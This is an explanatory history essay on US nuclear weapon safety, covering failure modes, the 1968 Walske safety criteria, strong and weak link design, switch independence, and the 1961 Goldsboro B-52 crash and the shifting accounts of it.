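# Nuclear Weapon Safety: What the Public and Experts Believed, and What Secrecy Hid

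## What can go wrong with a nuclear weapon, and who is responsible for preventing it

Nuclear weapon safety means keeping a nuclear weapon from exploding unless the proper authority has ordered it to. Reliability is the probability that the weapon works as designed once that order comes. No American nuclear weapon has accidentally produced a nuclear explosion, though many have burned, fallen out of aircraft or broken apart in crashes. In *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (2011), Alton Donnell, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, counted 32 American accidents in which a weapon's conventional explosive burned or detonated, or radioactive material escaped. Sandia is one of the three laboratories that design American nuclear weapons.

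Since 1945, the governments and laboratories that build nuclear weapons have told the public and one another that the chance of a nuclear accident is acceptably low. Judging such a safety claim requires some knowledge of how the weapon works, because it can fail in more than one way, and a claim about one kind of failure may not apply to another.

### How the weapon works

A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, explodes in two stages. The first stage, the primary, is a plutonium core (the pit) surrounded by high explosive, which is an ordinary chemical explosive. Detonators set off the explosive on all sides at once, and the blast squeezes the pit until the plutonium sustains a runaway chain reaction of splitting atoms, or fission. In modern designs, a little hydrogen gas in the pit fuses in the heat and speeds up the fission, a process designers call boosting. Energy from the primary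 then ignites the second stage, the secondary. The Congressional Research Service, in *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), says only that the secondary may contain uranium, lithium and other materials, and that it sits inside a case that surrounds both stages.

The explosive must compress the pit evenly for the weapon to work as designed. If a bullet or a fire sets off the explosive at a single point, the blast crushes the pit unevenly, and a well-designed weapon produces almost no nuclear yield. Engineers call this property one-point safety, and some early American designs lacked it.

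One-point safety is no help, however, if the weapon's own electrical system fires the detonators in the proper way. That system has three jobs: arming (connecting the power), fuzing (picking the moment) and firing (sending the pulse to the detonators). The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, used a declassified Sandia review to set out how it worked in the Mark 39, a hydrogen bomb of the late 1950s with a yield of about four megatons:

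1. A crew member pulled a pin by a cord from the cockpit, which readied a small generator in the bomb.
2. As the bomb left the aircraft, a cable pulled free and the generator supplied power.
3. Switches sensitive to air pressure operated as the bomb fell.
4. A parachute opened, and a timer gave the aircraft a chance to get clear.
5. Batteries came to life and charged the firing system.
6. On impact, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

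The signal could reach the detonators only if the crew had also used a 28-volt current from the cockpit to turn the ready-safe switch from "safe" to "armed". Nearly everything else in the sequence responded to physical events such as falling and hitting the ground. A bomb that falls out of a disintegrating bomber goes through the same events as one dropped on purpose, and at Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, only the ready-safe switch prevented a nuclear explosion.

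### Four kinds of failure

The failure people usually have in mind is an accidental nuclear detonation. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, defines a nuclear detonation as any release of nuclear energy greater than that of four pounds of TNT. An accidental detonation could destroy a city. Carl Carlson, a young Sandia physicist who surveyed the problem in 1959, also worried that the public might then force the military to cut back its nuclear forces, or that a government might mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

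A weapon can also contaminate a large area without a nuclear explosion if a fire or the high explosive scatters its plutonium. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, a review for the US House Armed Services Committee, Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) estimated that a detonation of the high explosive in one typical weapon could contaminate roughly 100 square kilometres downwind, and that cleaning up might cost half a billion dollars or more. They estimated that a fire would contaminate about one square kilometre. The explosion turns plutonium into particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, small enough to lodge in the lungs, while most particles from a fire are too large to inhale easily. In 1990 the United States had numerical limits for the risk of accidental nuclear detonation but none for plutonium scatter. An official could therefore truthfully say that a weapon met its numerical safety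 standards while revealing little about the risk of plutonium scatter, the more likely accident.

Unauthorised use is a different sort of failure, since the weapon works as designed but for the wrong person or without an order. Carlson's list of dangers included an "overzealous" officer and "impulsive or psychotic actions". The defences are guards, background checks, coded locks and the rule that nobody may be alone with a weapon. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) treats safety, security and use control as three disciplines, each with its own history, but in practice they overlap. Jason Weaver, a Sandia engineer, notes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that a crew member could turn on an early ready-safe switch by bumping the control or by playing with it out of boredom.

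Last, the weapon may fail to work when the president orders its use. A dud injures no bystanders and looks like a working weapon, so unlike a bomber crash, it can go unnoticed in peacetime. People discover the defect only if someone takes the weapon apart or explodes one like it in a test.

### Always and never

According to the Department of Defense, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never detonate anywhere else or for any other reason. Weaver calls this the "Always/Never" problem, borrowing from the political scientist Peter Feaver.

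Engineers working on reliability check that every part will work in the conditions the military expects, while those working on safety have to consider how parts will break in a crash or a fuel fire, where nobody can list the conditions in advance. The two goals also conflict, because every device that blocks an explosion has to allow one in wartime. Suppose a switch wrongly lets power through in one accident in a hundred and wrongly blocks it in one wartime use in a hundred. With two of these switches in series, failing independently, power gets through in only one accident in ten thousand, but about two weapons in a hundred are duds instead of one. In the late 1950s, Sandia engineers wanted to add a switch to missile warheads that would close only if it sensed the motion of a real flight. The Army objected that the switch would make the warheads less reliable.

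The W47, the warhead of the Navy's Polaris submarine missile, shows how badly the trade-off could turn out. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, described the case from inside Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which had designed the warhead. By 1958 the designers had not managed to make the W47's primary one-point safe by its design alone. The United States then stopped nuclear testing for three years, so they could not run the test explosions they needed to find a better design. They added a mechanical safing device, which kept the primary from producing a nuclear yield until the arming sequence moved the device out of the way. Other weapons had used such devices successfully, and the designers trusted this one.

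The mechanism corroded inside the warhead. When inspectors sampled the stockpile, they found that in many warheads it would not complete its arming motion. A large fraction of the W47s would have been duds, and the number was growing as the warheads aged. Livermore found no workable repair, so it replaced the whole primary with one it knew was one-point safe and certified the new design with a nuclear test. Miller and colleagues were Livermore managers arguing against tighter limits on testing, so they had a motive to stress how much the fix depended on testing, but no obvious motive to invent a failure that embarrassed their own laboratory.

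Safety and reliability do not always conflict. The replacement primary was one-point safe by design, which served both goals because it had no safing mechanism to corrode. The conflict is sharpest when safety depends on an added moving part, as in the first W47.

Making a warhead safer can also make it heavier. Insensitive high explosive, which is very hard to set off by fire or impact, has only about two-thirds the energy per pound of conventional high explosive, so a warhead needs more of it. In 1983 officials chose conventional explosive for the W88, the warhead of the Trident II submarine missile. According to Drell and colleagues, the safer explosive would have meant a modest cut in yield, a loss of perhaps 10 percent in range, or seven warheads on each missile instead of the eight the Navy wanted. Officials reasoned that missiles on submarines and at isolated bases posed little danger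 to the public. Their choice also matched the military's ranking of its requirements. Miller and colleagues reported that nuclear safety came first, then size and weight, then preventing plutonium scatter, with reliability and yield further down.

### Sealed pits and airborne alert

For the first dozen years, crews handled the "never" half of the problem by keeping the nuclear core out of the bomb. They assembled the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs on the Pacific island of Tinian shortly before use, and a green plug kept the firing circuit safe until someone swapped it for a red one. In later models, the crew or a mechanism could insert the core in flight. If a bomber crashed with the core outside the weapon, the high explosive might go off, but it could not cause a nuclear explosion.

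From the late 1950s the laboratories delivered sealed-pit weapons, whose cores were placed inside the high explosive at the factory. Donnell explains that this design protected the nuclear material from the environment, needed much less maintenance, suited forces that had to be ready at short notice, and spared crews from handling cores. But every crash or fire now involved a complete weapon, with plutonium next to explosive and only switches and design features to prevent a nuclear yield.

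In a secret 1987 review, which the National Security Archive published with *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), R. N. Brodie of Sandia wrote that safety had been achieved in a "visible and almost absolute manner" when cores were kept separate. An airman could see whether the core was in the bomb, but nobody could tell by looking at a sealed weapon whether its switches would survive a fire. Assurance that sealed weapons were safe depended on analysis that most people who lived or worked near them were in no position to do.

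Military plans also created more chances for an accident. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were told in 1958 that part of the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's bomber and missile force, had to stay on continual alert, "fully armed". In the 1960s the command kept B-52 bombers in the air around the clock with sealed-pit weapons on board. Each flight involved a take-off, mid-air refuelling and a landing, any of which could go wrong. The flights ended the day after a B-52 carrying four weapons crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. The stockpile was also growing in these years, and peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967.

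The people in charge knew that they were trading some safety for weapons that were reliable and quick to use. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff in February 1959 that an accidental detonation was "extremely remote". He disliked some of the safety pins and cords, and wanted "a point of balance" between safety and the weapon's reliability and speed of reaction. Carlson, writing that same month, called nuclear safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", and thought that no useful weapon could be absolutely safe. Brodie reached much the same view 28 years later, arguing that nobody could claim to be taking every possible step for safety while the Pentagon kept assembled weapons on combat-ready systems. Power and the Sandia men agreed that there was a trade-off but took different sides of it.

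### Who does what

American law and custom divide the work among several bodies.

| Body | Its part |
|---|---|
| Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories | Design the nuclear parts: primary, secondary and case |
| Sandia | Designs the parts that arm, fuze and fire the weapon, including its electrical safety devices, and fits the weapon to its missile or aircraft |
| Atomic Energy Commission (1946–1974) and its successors | Oversee the laboratories and factories; answer for design, production and dismantlement |
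| Department of Defense | Sets the military requirements and has custody for most of a weapon's life |
| Armed services | Store, guard, maintain and carry the weapons; today this means the Navy and the Air Force |
| Congress | Authorises and provides the money, confirms senior officials, holds hearings |

The commission's duties passed to the Energy Research and Development Administration in 1974 and to the Department of Energy in 1977. The National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency within that department, has carried them out since 2000. Contractors run the laboratories and factories. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency has around 2,000 federal employees in a total workforce of more than 62,000, or about 30 contractor staff for each federal employee who might oversee them.

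The Department of Defense and the nuclear agency share responsibility for the connection between a weapon and its aircraft or missile, and for preventing and responding to accidents. These are the areas where each most needs the other's information.

Congress can ask about anything, and it commissioned the Drell review in 1990, but it does not usually focus on warhead safety. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) lists the subjects that members raised at five hearings in the spring of 2026. These include budgets, the production of new pits, construction costs, Iran and nuclear testing, but not the risk of an accidental detonation.

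Miller and colleagues wrote that only "those few experts who are directly responsible for weapon certification" could determine whether the programme for finding and fixing faults in the stockpile was adequate. Those experts worked for the laboratories whose weapons they were certifying. Secrecy law kept most other people from seeing the designs.

Even the most senior officials did not always know about the risks of nuclear weapons. Papers of the Joint Chiefs from March 1958 record a conversation in which President Eisenhower and the Joint Chiefs' chairman, General Nathan Twining, spoke optimistically about weapon safety to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. Neither American knew that sealed-pit weapons were about to enter the arsenal. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, pointed out that their assurances did not fit the new design, and that a crash could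 now scatter plutonium widely enough to force an evacuation. That August, an officer briefing Eisenhower on the sealed-pit weapons told him that, with proper controls, the probability of an inadvertent nuclear detonation "approaches zero".

At Sandia, Carlson had trouble getting accident records from the armed services. In his 1959 survey, he asked the Pentagon to set up a regular channel for passing them on. The engineers who understood the switches were therefore short of evidence about accidents, which was held by officers who had not designed the switches. Eisenhower depended on what both groups chose to tell him, and the public depended on Eisenhower. Who in that chain knew enough to judge a safety claim?

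## How engineers set and try to prove a safety standard

The laboratory engineers understood the weapons better than anyone else in that chain, but until 1968 they had no agreed definition of a safe weapon. Offices had written different numbers into their documents, and often nobody could tell what the numbers measured. When the Pentagon settled on a limit of one in a million for accidents, the engineers had to rely on arguments that their weapons met it, because a probability that low is far too small to measure by experiment.

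### Two early studies

In July 1957 Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense and a former president of Sandia, asked the Atomic Energy Commission to study how to make nuclear weapons safer. A board of military officers had just reviewed 14 sealed-pit projects and made 18 recommendations. Stevens, who joined Sandia that year and later managed much of its safety work, recalls that some colleagues accused the officers of "incredible what-iffing", but the laboratory acted on their findings.

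Carlson's 1959 survey was a response to Quarles. According to the National Security Archive, Carlson put the chance of a spontaneous nuclear detonation at one in a hundred million. This estimate left out human error, a large omission given how much he worried about what people might do with the weapons. He concluded that the electrical systems offered the best opportunities for improvement. For example, a bomber crew could arm a bomb with two simple switching operations, and if a bomb had armed itself, the crew could not make it safe again without turning a power switch back on. Livermore preferred mechanical devices inside the primary, like the one that later corroded in the W47. The laboratories took about a year to agree on the survey's text.

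By October 1961, when Sandia finished a second study, the armed services were moving sealed-pit weapons to overseas bases and keeping many of them on high alert. The National Security Archive (2022), which obtained the study through a freedom of information request, lists the four causes of detonation that concerned the laboratories:

- equipment that malfunctions by itself, a possibility "never assumed to be negligible"
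- equipment that fails because of its surroundings, as in a fire or a crash
- accidental human actions
- deliberate unauthorised use

Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) aimed for a "satisfactory balance" between safety in peacetime and the needs of military use. Del Olson, who led Sandia's safety work, wrote six design principles for it, which Stevens reproduces. Designers should put several components between any source of energy and the detonators, each responding to a different condition. They should store energy in a form that cannot fire the weapon until it is converted, such as in a 28-volt battery whose output must be raised to a high voltage. The detonators should need far more energy than a stray signal is likely to carry, and a part that breaks should leave the weapon safer than before. Much of this good engineering advice survives in today's weapons, but it gave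 designers no way to decide when a weapon was safe enough.

### Where one in a million came from

Weaver describes an earlier Defense Department study that assumed the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters such as earthquakes. It recommended limiting the chance of an accidental explosion to one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs. A second study put the chance at one in ten million for a weapon that stayed in storage for its whole life. Once the weapons were on aircraft, however, that study's figures implied a one-in-five chance of a hydrogen bomb exploding in any decade, and a certainty for atomic bombs.

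The Pentagon tells designers what it wants from a new weapon in a document called the Military Characteristics. For the earliest sealed-pit weapons, these documents allowed a chance of accidental detonation between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000. By the mid-1960s a typical document set the limit at one in a million for detonations due to "random component failure" in storage, transport, handling and maintenance. But it was unclear whether this meant one in a million for each weapon, for each year or for the whole stockpile.

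In Stevens's reconstruction, Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons, reasoned that if the limit applied to each weapon, and the country had about 10,000 weapons, then the chance that one of them would explode was 10,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a hundred. No one in authority could accept that figure politically. (The real stockpile was about three times larger, so the true product was closer to three in a hundred.) But Sandia's engineers told Walske that they had meant a chance of one in a million for each weapon in an accident.

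Walske suggested separate limits for accidents and for everyday conditions. In discussion, the participants kept one in a million for accidents and set the everyday limit at one in a billion. For ten thousand weapons, one in a billion each adds up to one in 100,000, which seemed politically tolerable. They had worked backwards to the everyday limit from a total that officials could defend, and the accident limit was what Sandia's designers said they were already aiming for, so neither was based on measurements of how weapons behave in accidents.

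Walske issued these limits on 14 March 1968, and the Pentagon sent the Atomic Energy Commission a matching rule for one-point safety on 3 April. Engineers call the limits and the rule the Walske criteria.

| Situation | Highest permitted probability | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before launch (warheads) or the pre-arm signal (bombs) | 1 in 1,000,000,000 of a premature nuclear detonation | Each weapon, over its lifetime |
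| Abnormal conditions such as accidents, before the same point | 1 in 1,000,000 of a premature nuclear detonation | Each weapon, each time it is in an accident or exposed to such conditions |
| The high explosive detonates from any one point | 1 in 1,000,000 of a nuclear yield above that of four pounds of TNT | Each such detonation |

A weapon has to survive normal conditions and still work, while in abnormal conditions it may break but has to stay safe. Donnell quotes a 2009 Department of Energy order that still contains the same figures of one in a billion and one in a million.

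The first two limits apply only to detonations caused by "component malfunctions", and they assume that the weapon receives no input signals except specified ones, such as those for monitoring. They therefore cover the equipment failures on Sandia's 1961 list, but not a crew member who arms a bomb by mistake or on purpose. Stevens thought that nobody could put a meaningful probability on deliberate misuse because it depends on who is trying, which is a fair reason for leaving it out. But leaving it out means that one in a billion was never the chance of a weapon exploding without an order, although a reader could easily take it that way.

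The risk allowed by the accident limit also depends on how often accidents happen, which the armed services control more than the designers do. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his 1987 review, Brodie translated the criteria into an annual risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons. That figure holds if weapons last about ten years and one of them is in an accident each year. If a bomber carrying four weapons crashes every few months, the risk from accidents is more than ten times higher, even though every weapon on board meets the standard.

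Walske wrote in his covering letter that he did not expect the standards to increase development times or costs. He evidently believed that existing designs, or something close to them, would pass. Sandia's experiments with fire and crushing soon undermined that belief.

### Checking one-point safety

Under the one-point safety rule, designers assume that in an accident the high explosive will start to detonate at one place. It could start at two places at once, but Stevens says specialists agreed to disregard this as too unlikely. Donnell reported in 2011 that designers had to evaluate the possibility of detonation from several points but still had no numerical requirement to meet.

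Designers checked one-point safety by calculation and experiment. At Los Alamos they studied what would happen if the explosive detonated at its outer surface, where a fragment or a fire would probably set it off. In 1957 full-scale nuclear tests in the Plumbbob series revealed safety problems in a Los Alamos design for the warhead of the first American ballistic missiles. The programme dropped the design and adapted another, even though the warhead was among the most urgent projects in the country after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

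The halt in nuclear testing from late 1958 to 1961 took away the most direct check, so Los Alamos physicists turned to hydronuclear experiments, which released less fission energy than a pound of TNT. They built a test device with much less fissile material than the real weapon, set off the explosive at one point and measured how much fission took place. Then they repeated the experiment with a little more fissile material each time, until they could estimate what a complete core would do. The experiments exposed one-point problems in some weapons of the time, but the laboratories could not make all the necessary design changes until full testing resumed. The method gave estimates only for the starting points that the physicists chose to test, so it could not by itself establish a probability of one in a million.

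In 1963 the Pentagon simply required that an accidental detonation of the explosive produce no more than four pounds of nuclear yield. A few years later, Stevens recalls, one estimate put the chance of a larger yield at about one in a thousand if the detonation started at one particular point. Most people had understood the requirement to mean one in a million. One way to meet it was to argue that an accident was unlikely to set off the explosive at exactly that point. If that chance was also about one in a thousand, multiplying the two gave one in a million, and the weapon passed.

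Stevens considered this an example of a fundamental weakness in such calculations, because it ignores how errors in each number carry over into the answer. Both figures were rough, and if each was ten times too low, the real risk was one in ten thousand, a hundred times the limit. There was also no obvious way to check the chance of an accident striking one small spot on a sphere of explosive.

The rule of April 1968 appears to close this loophole. It applies once the explosive has detonated at "any one point", so designers have to assume that the detonation starts at the worst possible point, however unlikely that is. *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB* (comprehensive test ban), by the physicist Frank von Hippel, describes how three-dimensional computer calculations later showed that some warheads did not meet the rule.

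### How a design is meant to stay safe

One-point safety does not protect against the weapon's own firing system, so engineers also have to keep electricity from reaching the detonators in accidents they cannot foresee. The approach Sandia developed after 1968 is easiest to understand using the example of a fire.

If a bomber burns on a runway with a bomb on board, insulation can melt, wires can touch, and current from the aircraft can reach the bomb. In many older bombs, that current could turn the ready-safe switch. In a newer bomb, the parts that fire the detonators sit inside a metal enclosure that keeps stray electricity out. Sandia calls the enclosed space the "exclusion region" and the principle "isolation."

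The weapon still has to work in war, so power must be able to enter it through the strong links, mechanical switches built to stay safe even when an accident destroys them. As Weaver explains, a strong link lets power through only after it receives a particular complex pattern, the unique signal. Engineers choose a pattern that a short circuit or a lightning strike is extremely unlikely to produce. The weapon does not store the pattern and receives it only when the crew deliberately arms the weapon. If the wrong pattern arrives, the strong link locks permanently in the safe position. A fall from a broken aircraft, as happened at Goldsboro, does not produce the unique signal.

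A hot enough fire will eventually destroy any enclosure and any switch. Designers therefore include a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to work and that fails early. It often contains a material that melts well below the temperature at which the strong links and the enclosure fail. When it melts, the bomb becomes a dud. The strong links may fail a few minutes later, but the electricity they let in can no longer set off the bomb.

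Donnell calls this assured safety, meaning that isolation has to last until the weapon can no longer work. The approach is attractive because engineers need to know which part fails first, rather than how hot the fire will be or how long it will burn. They can find the melting point of a metal far more easily than the probability of a particular crash. The argument still depends on both parts being exposed to roughly the same heat. If flames reach a strong link long before they reach the weak link, the strong link could fail first, so the layout of the parts matters as well as their materials.

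Strong and weak links do not stop the explosive from detonating on impact and scattering plutonium. Insensitive high explosive makes that much less likely. It also reduces how often a weapon has to rely on being one-point safe, but it makes no difference to the one-in-a-million rule, which assumes the explosive has detonated. The Walske criteria set no numerical limit on plutonium scatter, so they did not force designers to accept the extra weight of the safer explosive. Von Hippel notes that only a quarter of the stockpile had it in 1990. Some warheads also had a fire-resistant pit, with a shell designed to hold molten plutonium through several hours of burning jet fuel.

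### Why the switches have to be independent

Nobody knows how to build one switch and show that it fails only once in a million accidents. Weaver therefore adds independence to the list of principles. Engineers aim for safety subsystems that each fail about once in a thousand accidents, and use more than one. Two of them give

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

and three give one in a billion. According to Donnell, a design needs at least three safety subsystems, usually two for abnormal conditions and one for normal ones.

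The multiplication is correct only if the failure of one switch makes the failure of the other no more likely. Suppose that one accident in ten thousand does something that defeats both switches together. Perhaps a steel beam crushes the side of the bomb where both of them sit, or both contain a seal from the same bad batch. The chance that both fail is now about

1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000 = 101/1,000,000

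or roughly one in 9,900. The design is about a hundred times worse than the limit, and the shared cause accounts for nearly all of the risk. Making each switch ten times better would hardly help.

An engineer who tested the switches separately would see nothing wrong, because each would still fail about once in a thousand trials. The problem appears only when they are tested together. If the switches are independent and one has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is one in a thousand. With the shared cause, that chance rises to about one in ten. To keep the chance that both fail near one in a million, the combined chance of all shared causes must be below about one in a million. So engineers who split a very hard claim into two manageable ones still have to support a third claim, that the switches are independent, which is as hard to test as the original.

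To show that a weapon meets its safety standard, engineers rely mostly on keeping its systems separate. Stevens explains that Sandia also kept the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use separate from the safety devices. The two shared no hardware, and different groups of engineers worked on each. Extra protection can do harm if it opens a new path into the weapon. Jack Howard, a senior Sandia manager, warned the physicist Edward Teller in 1967 that the wires for a coded lock might carry lightning into a warhead.

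The military can also undo the independence of safety features after the designers have finished. The B61-5 bomb was the first weapon with the new safety hardware, but the ageing F-4 fighters that carried it on alert for NATO could not send the unique signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send it on the ground as late as possible, when they entered the code for the lock. The Air Force chose instead to use a bypass switch on the bomb's case during loading. Bombs then stood on alert with one of their two safety features against nuclear detonation disabled. If each feature had a one in a thousand chance of failing, a bomb that met the standard on paper had about a one in a thousand chance of its protection failing once it was on the aircraft.

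### From argument to certificate

Testing whole weapons is not a practical way to prove that they meet the standard. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one accident in a million leads to a nuclear explosion, engineers would need to put about three million weapons through realistic accidents without a single nuclear explosion. That is nearly a hundred times the largest stockpile the United States ever had. Far too few real accidents have happened to provide enough data. Showing that a single switch fails less than once in a thousand times takes about three thousand trials without a failure. That is more feasible, although Donnell points out that such tests often destroy the part. He adds that the facilities to reproduce some accidents do not exist, and that no number of tests would be enough because nobody can list all the accidents that might happen.

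Calculation has limits too. In the mid-1960s George Ellison, a Sandia engineer, was developing a program to calculate the probability that a complicated system would fail. He tried it on an imaginary electric kitchen stove, which, according to Stevens, was too complicated for the program. Today's engineers have much better models of how a weapon heats up, bends and conducts electricity, and they check them against physical tests, but a model can still include only the accidents and shared causes of failure that somebody thought of.

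Engineers therefore certify an argument supported by evidence. In Donnell's account, designers first write a short explanation, called the nuclear safety theme, of how isolation, the unique signal and the weak link will keep the weapon safe. Then they identify every feature that the theme depends on. They use fault trees to find where one failure would matter most. These diagrams trace an unwanted explosion back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The factory gives the identified features a special marking and tighter controls, because inspectors often cannot check a finished part without destroying it. Finally, the designers write a specification explaining how the weapon meets each requirement.

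Reviewers from inside and outside the design organisation then challenge the case. Donnell gives the designers "sole responsibility" for proving that the design is safe. He also admits that some aspects of a design never live up to the perfection that "assured safety" implies. This review is much better than a bare assurance, because a reviewer can ask what the weak link is made of, or why a fire could not reach both strong links at once. But the reviewers need access to secret designs, and they still rely on judgement when they conclude that two parts are independent. Weapons designed before these principles lacked even this kind of argument. According to the National Security Archive, Sandia's experts found in the mid-1970s that they could not show analytically how unsafe a given weapon was.

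Stevens, who had spent much of his career trying to get weapons to meet the criteria, did not think the numbers described a known risk. In the foreword to his history, he complained about the "warm feelings" that officials create with phrases such as "vanishingly small", which Sandia's president had used in 1977. Stevens wrote that the public had to realise that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

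On the same page, Stevens defended fixed thresholds. A weapon had to reach the agreed level before anyone could deploy it, and the president had to accept that it had done so. Beyond that level, Stevens saw no reason to reward a design for being "safer", and thought that competing designs should win on cost, size or weight. This is hard to reconcile with his own warning that nobody can really know the risk. If he is right, nobody can be sure that a weapon has passed the threshold, and a design with an extra margin of safety is worth paying for. One in a million makes more sense as an instruction to designers not to rely on a single switch, like the one that saved North Carolina, but to find at least two barriers that will not fail for the same reason. It is much less trustworthy as an estimate of how often a bomb in a burning aircraft would explode.

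## What the accident record shows about the risk

Real crashes and fires separately test the engineers' arguments, because they expose weapons to conditions that no designer chose. The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons* lists 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. But so few accidents can rule out only quite large risks, and at Goldsboro a single switch kept one bomb from exploding.

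### The Goldsboro accident

On the night of 23–24 January 1961, a B-52 was flying an airborne alert mission off the East Coast with two Mark 39 bombs. During refuelling, the tanker crew noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. H. D. Bickelman of Sandia reconstructed what followed in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961). The base told the pilot to stay over the ocean and burn off fuel. Then the leak became a rupture, and the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in two minutes. The pilot headed inland and, preparing to land, was testing the controls at about 10,000 feet when he lost control and the aircraft broke up. Five of the eight people on board survived. They reported that when they bailed out, both bombs were still in place and all the switches were set to "safe".

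The rules for these flights required the crew to keep the bomb-rack lock and two cockpit arming controls sealed in their safe positions, and to leave the safing pins in the bombs. The pins came out only if pulled horizontally, so a simple fall would not remove them. But the crew could pull them in flight with a cord that ran to the cockpit. As the B-52 broke up, its twisting structure pulled the cord and drew the pins from both bombs. When the bombs left the aircraft, their arming rods pulled free, which started their generators.

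One bomb's parachute opened. The low-voltage battery activated, the pressure switches closed, the timer ran its full cycle and the high-voltage battery activated. The bomb landed upright with its nose about 18 inches into the soil and its parachute in the trees. According to Brodie's 1987 review, which Wellerstein quotes, the crush switch then sent the signal to fire. The ready-safe switch, which Bickelman calls the arm/safe switch, was still at "safe", and the bomb did not explode.

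This last barrier, the arm/safe switch, was inside the bomb, although some accounts place it in the cockpit. Only the cockpit control was supposed to be able to move it. Investigators found only parts of the cockpit control boxes and could not determine their condition, so they inferred from the state of the bombs that the controls had stayed at "safe". Bickelman also found a high-voltage safing switch at "safe", but he credited only the arm/safe switch with preventing the explosion. This may be because the high-voltage switch would have moved once the arm/safe switch let power through, in which case it was not an independent barrier.

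The other bomb's parachute failed to open, and the bomb buried itself in waterlogged farmland. Its timer had run for only 12 to 15 seconds and had not finished when the bomb hit the ground, so the high-voltage battery never fired. From the timer, investigators estimated that the bomb had separated at 2,000 to 3,000 feet. When they dug it out, its ready-safe switch pointed to "arm". They took the switch apart and concluded that the impact had wrecked the mechanism and that the contacts had never moved to the armed position.

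### How the account changed

Bickelman wrote within weeks that the safety features of both bombs "behaved in a normal manner". Two other Sandia engineers, J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland, worried about the cords. According to the National Security Archive, they urged the Air Force to speed up a modification already under way to remove them. General Power had wanted to get rid of the cords two years earlier because he found them operationally inconvenient. Stevens recalls that the Air Force took this type of bomb off deployment and kept it in storage until the modification was complete.

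Senior officials described the accident in more alarming terms. In January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Pentagon and State Department officials that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented nuclear explosions in North Carolina and Texas. Twenty years later, according to Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013), he said that the North Carolina bomb had gone through six of the seven steps needed to detonate.

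In a 1969 memo, Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia, checked a popular account of the 1961 crash. He found errors in it, including an exaggerated yield, but agreed that the danger had been real. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo through a freedom of information request while writing *Command and Control*, a history of nuclear weapon accidents, and it became public in 2013. *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2013) quotes Jones's judgement that the Mark 39 bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne-alert role". According to Truthdig's *When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone*, Jones counted four safety mechanisms, three of which had failed to operate properly, and thought that an electrical jolt could easily have shorted the fourth.

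McNamara's "six of seven" and Jones's "three of four" describe the same bomb. McNamara counted steps towards an explosion, while Jones counted devices meant to prevent one, so neither fraction measures how close the bomb came to exploding. "Failed" also oversimplifies what happened to Jones's three devices. According to an account of the memo posted in *Atom bomb nearly exploded over North Carolina in 1961*, a Physics Forums discussion, one was never effective in the air, and the break-up of the aircraft defeated the other two.

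Later documents added mistakes as well as details. Brodie's secret 1987 review states that the break-up pulled the pin from one bomb and that the high explosive in the free-falling bomb detonated. Bickelman had found the pins gone from both bombs. His colleagues had at first suspected a detonation because of the crater, but dropped the idea when they dug up intact parts. The Defense Department's public summary also states that no explosion occurred. Brodie or his source had probably repeated the early suspicion. When the National Security Archive published de Montmollin and Hoagland's analysis in June 2014, its editor at first identified the free-falling bomb as the close call, then corrected this two days later after hearing from Schlosser. In 2021 the government released much fuller versions of the 1961 reports, including charts of each bomb's arming sequence. These versions confirmed that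 the ready-safe switch had stopped the bomb with the open parachute from detonating.

In a Sandia film that Schlosser shared with Wellerstein, one speaker imagines some people saying of the Goldsboro accident that "hey, the bomb worked exactly like designed", and others saying that "all but one switch operated". The film also mentions about thirty incidents in which ready-safe switches had operated inadvertently. We can't calculate the odds of disaster at Goldsboro from that number without knowing how many switches were in service, for how long, and how quickly crews found the faulty ones. But the incidents do show that the last barrier was a type of switch with a history of operating inadvertently.

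Stevens describes how this could happen. In 1962, at an overseas base, a crew unloaded four Mark 28 bombs that had been on alert and found all four ready-safe switches armed. Paul Souder of Sandia spent seven months tracing the cause to a loose nut in a junction box on the aircraft. The nut had connected an old radar-heating circuit to the arming line, bypassing the cockpit control. If the aircraft had broken up in the air with the bombs aboard, their ready-safe switches would have offered no protection.

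Even a correctly set switch could fail to block power. According to *1961 Goldsboro B-52 crash*, an online encyclopedia article, the Pentagon's Defense Atomic Support Agency examined a bomb from another crash in which the low-voltage batteries had activated even though the switch was set to "safe". A short circuit in a cable had probably bypassed the switch. The bomb already had the modification that Sandia's engineers had wanted to speed up after Goldsboro.

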